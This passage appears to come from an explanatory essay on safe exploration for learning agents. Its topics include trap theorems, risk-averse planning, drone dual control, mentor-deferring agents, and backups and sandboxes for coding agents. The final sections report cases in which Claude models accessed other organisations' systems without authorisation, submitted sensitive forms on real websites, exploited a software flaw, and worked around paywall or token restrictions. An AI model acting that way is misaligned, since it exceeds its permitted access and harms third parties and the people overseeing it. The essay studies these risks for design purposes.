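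4. So it is not optimal in every world.

An agent that is optimal everywhere must keep trying everything. If a course of action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. The proof assumes that the real world offers no way to earn close to the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring.

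The theorem proves that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or permanently loses access to whatever could destroy it, so it does not quite establish that the agent will meet every trap. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself. That description is usually fair, but an engineer can also make a trap inaccessible by fencing it off, without otherwise weakening the agent.

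The result also concerns infinite time and agents that can't rule out any computable environment. Language models that settle on one button after a few rounds fall far short of that standard. The main lesson for designers is not to require a guarantee of success in every possible world.

An agent that is optimal for its prior gives no such guarantee and can stop exploring. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one option always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second option once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try in round 100, the agent is 99% sure that the date will never come. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, which is below the certain 0.5, so the agent stops trying the second option.

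The agent may be wrong to stop probing, and it will never find out. Such incomplete learning can keep an agent alive in a world with traps, although it looked like a defect earlier. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, an idea he never tested.

### Exploring only where return is possible

Cohen and colleagues' list of approaches to safe exploration includes a rule that the agent may take an action only if it will probably be able to return to its current state. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel developed this approach in 2012 and tested it on simulated Martian terrain. A rover following this rule can explore gentle slopes but stays off any slope that may be too steep to climb back up. Finding the best policy that meets the condition is computationally intractable in general, so their method searches a smaller set of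 policies that are guaranteed to meet it.

The agent needs some initial knowledge of what it can undo. If it doesn't know which slopes it can climb, for example, it can't know that any first step is safe. The designer also has to limit the risk for the whole run instead of for each step. An agent that accepts an independent 1% risk of getting stuck at every step has a 63% chance of getting stuck within 100 steps.

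An agent that follows this rule never takes an irreversible step, even when it should. For example, sending finished work to a user is irreversible, so a coding agent that followed the rule strictly would never deliver anything. Such an agent needs a separate rule for irreversible steps that are part of its task.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

An agent can also plan for its worse outcomes instead of its average one. A common measure is conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary average, and smaller values are more pessimistic. Without traps, the four-round plan that begins with the index has these possible totals:

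| Total reward | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 5% | 20% |

An agent that averages over the worst half of outcomes stays with searching, which scores 2.4 points to the plan's 1.8. It would do the same for any α below about 0.98, because the plan's small average advantage depends on the 20% of cases in which all four tries succeed.

In 2021 Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes applied this measure to the total reward in a Bayes-adaptive decision problem, so that the agent guards against both bad luck and the possibility that one of its worse hypotheses is true. They treat planning as a game against an opponent who can shift the odds towards bad outcomes, but only within a limit, and they solve this game approximately by simulating possible futures.

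Disliking bad outcomes can also make an agent probe more. In the earlier example, one of ten doors gives a point each time the agent opens it. If the map instead took five of the ten rounds to read, reading it would earn exactly 5 points. Trying the doors in turn would earn 5.5 points on average, but an average of only 3 in the worst half of cases. An agent that maximises its average reward would therefore try the doors, while one that maximises its average over the worst half of cases would read the map.

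The method still needs a prior that includes the trap, and the designer has to choose α. It also gives up average reward when nothing permanent is at stake, because it treats a harmless run of bad luck like a trap that loses the same number of points.

Meta-training can build similar preferences into a model with fixed weights. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues showed in 2022 that changing how the simulator generates experience can make agents sensitive to risk and to ambiguity. An ambiguity-sensitive agent acts differently when it recognises that it lacks knowledge. A simple version is to train the model on a higher proportion of bad indexes than it will meet in use. If the simulator draws the index's success rate p with density 2(1 − p) instead of uniformly, the four-round plan averages 2.107 points in training, and the model learns to stay with the search.

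The drawback is that training fixes the pessimism in the weights, so users can't easily adjust it for a task where mistakes are harmless.

### Checking each probe against a backup plan

Robotics engineers often know enough about their machines to calculate which experiments are safe. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, let a drone experiment only while it has a safe plan to fall back on. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, developed the method further under the name Dual-gatekeeper.

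In their main example, a drone has to fly around obstacles without knowing how strongly the air slows it down. It knows only that its drag coefficient lies between 0 and 1. Each time it plans, it goes through these steps:

1. Compute a backup plan that reaches the goal safely for every drag coefficient and every disturbance still considered possible.
2. Design manoeuvres of different lengths that would reveal more about the drag.
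3. Reject any manoeuvre that might hit an obstacle or might end where the backup plan could not safely take over.
4. Reject any manoeuvre whose predicted extra cost exceeds what is left of a fixed exploration budget.
5. Fly the remaining manoeuvre with the highest score, or follow the backup plan if none remains.
6. Use the new measurements to narrow the range of possible drag coefficients, then plan again.

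The score is the predicted reduction in uncertainty multiplied by e^(−λT), where T is the length of the manoeuvre and λ sets how strongly the drone prefers to learn early.

Naveed and colleagues compared this with three other methods in simulation. The table gives the cost of each mission as a percentage of the cost without learning.

| Method | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
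| No learning | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Learning from ordinary flight | 70.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Weighted reward for information | 91.3 | 81.5 | 80.8 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 64.1 | 77.7 | 77.2 |

Most of the saving came simply from having the drone learn. Ordinary flight removed more than 98% of the initial uncertainty in every scenario, and deliberate experiments made a substantial difference only in the first. The weighted reward led to slightly more learning but worse results, as exploration bonuses did in Klenske and Hennig's tests. The simulations show little about how the budget affects behaviour, because the drone used none of it in the first scenario and about 6% at most in the others.

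The safety guarantee holds only if the true drag coefficient lies in the initial range, disturbances stay within a known limit, the drone observes its position and speed exactly, and it has a workable backup plan every time it replans. The budget has no comparable guarantee because it limits the predicted cost of exploration, and the actual cost may be higher.

The score also rewards any reduction in uncertainty, even if it doesn't help the mission. This isn't a problem when the only unknown is drag, which affects the whole flight. But with many unknowns, the drone might use its budget on irrelevant ones.

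A racing car with unknown tyre grip is a harder case because its backup plan, to drive normally for a while and then follow the centre line of the track, is not guaranteed to be safe. The car simulates both the experiment and the backup with many random values of grip and disturbance, and accepts the pair only if each is safe with a high enough probability, such as 99%. These estimates can be wrong if the assumed range or probabilities of those values are wrong.

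### Asking a mentor

If nobody can calculate which experiments are safe, the agent can leave exploration to someone it trusts. Cohen and colleagues describe an idealised agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. It either takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs or lets a mentor choose. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choice and the result. It updates its beliefs about the mentor only after actions the mentor chose, so it does not mistake its own choices for the mentor's.

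In the long run, Mentee provably does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be close to optimal but must not lead the agent into a trap. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes, an approximate version did better than both its weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Because the guarantee covers only the long run, it doesn't rule out a serious mistake early on. The full agent also considers every computable environment, which no real computer can do.

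Cohen and colleagues mention other agents that ask for help only when their best and worst actions look about equally good, when a very low reward is likely, or when the situation resembles nothing they know. An earlier method by Kosoy is stricter and lets the agent take an action in a given state only after the mentor has taken it there. The agent must therefore recognise the same state again, which is rarely possible in a complex environment.

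How often an agent must ask a mentor for help depends on how much it can generalise. Benjamin Plaut and colleagues studied this in 2024 and 2025. In their 2024 model, each decision has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent maximises the product of these chances. They proved that, in general, an agent must keep asking at a constant rate or it will almost certainly cause catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is learnable and the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations, the rate of asking can fall towards zero.

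Many coding agents propose an action and ask the user to approve it, instead of asking the user to choose one. Cohen and colleagues consider asking for approval better when the mentor can recognise dangerous actions, because it interferes less with the agent's work. But a mentor who would never take a dangerous series of actions may still fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it. For example, a user may approve a 200-character command that they don't understand and would never have written. For an unfamiliar and irreversible step, the agent will often learn more by asking how the user would do it.

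### Can pessimism stop learning altogether?

An agent that avoids every possible trap may never learn that most of them are harmless. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to the index being dangerous, meaning that any failure ends the game, and a 90% probability to failures being harmless. A failure then has a 10% chance of ending the game, well above the 2.9% limit. With four rounds left, the optimal agent uses the search in every round and still assigns the same 10% probability at the end. Turn-off has a similar effect, but in this case a bolder action would not solve the problem.

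The agent can safely learn whether the index is dangerous by asking a reliable person. The answer is worth 0.9 × 0.033 = 0.03 points with four rounds left and 0.08 points with five. The agent should ask when doing so would lose it fewer points than the answer is worth. An agent that considered only the worst case would refuse to try the index if there were any chance of danger, so it would need an answer that ruled the danger out completely.

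Naveed and colleagues' drone plans for the worst case among the drag coefficients that its measurements have not yet ruled out. As that range narrows, it can safely fly manoeuvres that it previously had to reject. A drone that planned for the worst case without learning had costs 28% to 41% higher than the one that learned from ordinary flight.

The objection still holds if no informative action is safe under the agent's initial beliefs and the agent has nobody to ask. The agent then remains ignorant, and whether this is a mistake depends on the stakes. In the four-round example, an agent that never tries a harmless index loses 0.033 points on average, while one that fails fatally in the first round loses 1.8.

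### Copies, backups and questions

Language-model agents often have better options than a rover on Mars, because software is easy to copy. Suppose the coding agent has to convert the times in a live database and thinks there is a 0.7 probability that they are in UTC. A correct conversion earns 10 points, but a wrong one destroys the only record of the original times and loses 1,000.

The agent should convert only if the odds in favour of UTC are better than 100 to 1. If the errors are independent, each match from the script it used earlier multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5.

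| Matches in a row | Odds in favour of UTC | Average result of converting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 to 1 | −293 |
| 1 | 10.5 to 1 | −78 |
| 2 | 47 to 1 | −11 |
| 3 | 213 to 1 | +5 |

It needs three matches in a row. The agent can instead back up the database first. If restoring the backup reduces the loss from a mistake to 10 points, converting at once is worth 4 points on average, even without a check. The backup also protects against mistakes the agent hasn't thought of, but it helps only if someone notices the mistake while the backup still exists.

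An agent can also look for cheap, reversible ways to learn:

- A sandbox is an isolated copy in which the agent can run the conversion and inspect the result.
- A dry run lists what a command would change without changing anything.
- A read-only query lets the agent look at records without altering them.
- A question to the user may settle the matter with no technical risk.

The safer alternatives to a risky probe all have limits. A sandbox may lack the unusual records that cause trouble in the live system, and a dry run lists only the effects its programmers anticipated. A read-only query can still expose private data or slow down a busy server. If the agent asks the user instead, the user may not know the answer, and training an agent to ask at the right moments is a separate problem.

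An agent must also judge correctly whether it is in a sandbox, because even a sound rule for safe exploration can allow harmful actions if the agent mistakes a live system for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't identify it until August, so the agent could not have learned from the consequences while it worked.

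### Harm that the agent does not see

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes other actions that affected third parties. In some cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

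Actions with lasting effects, such as submitting a form on someone else's website, matter for safe exploration whether or not the agent takes them to learn something. Resetting the agent's environment does not withdraw the form. A rule that only requires the agent to be able to return to its previous state could allow the submission, because the agent can go back to the same page. An agent that solves the Bellman equation exactly could also submit the form if its reward leaves out the harm to the people who receive it.

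Designers can include a probe's effects on others in the agent's state and reward, but only if they know about those effects in advance. They can also remove the agent's access. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This keeps test runs away from other people's websites, but the tests then provide less evidence about how Claude behaves on the live web.
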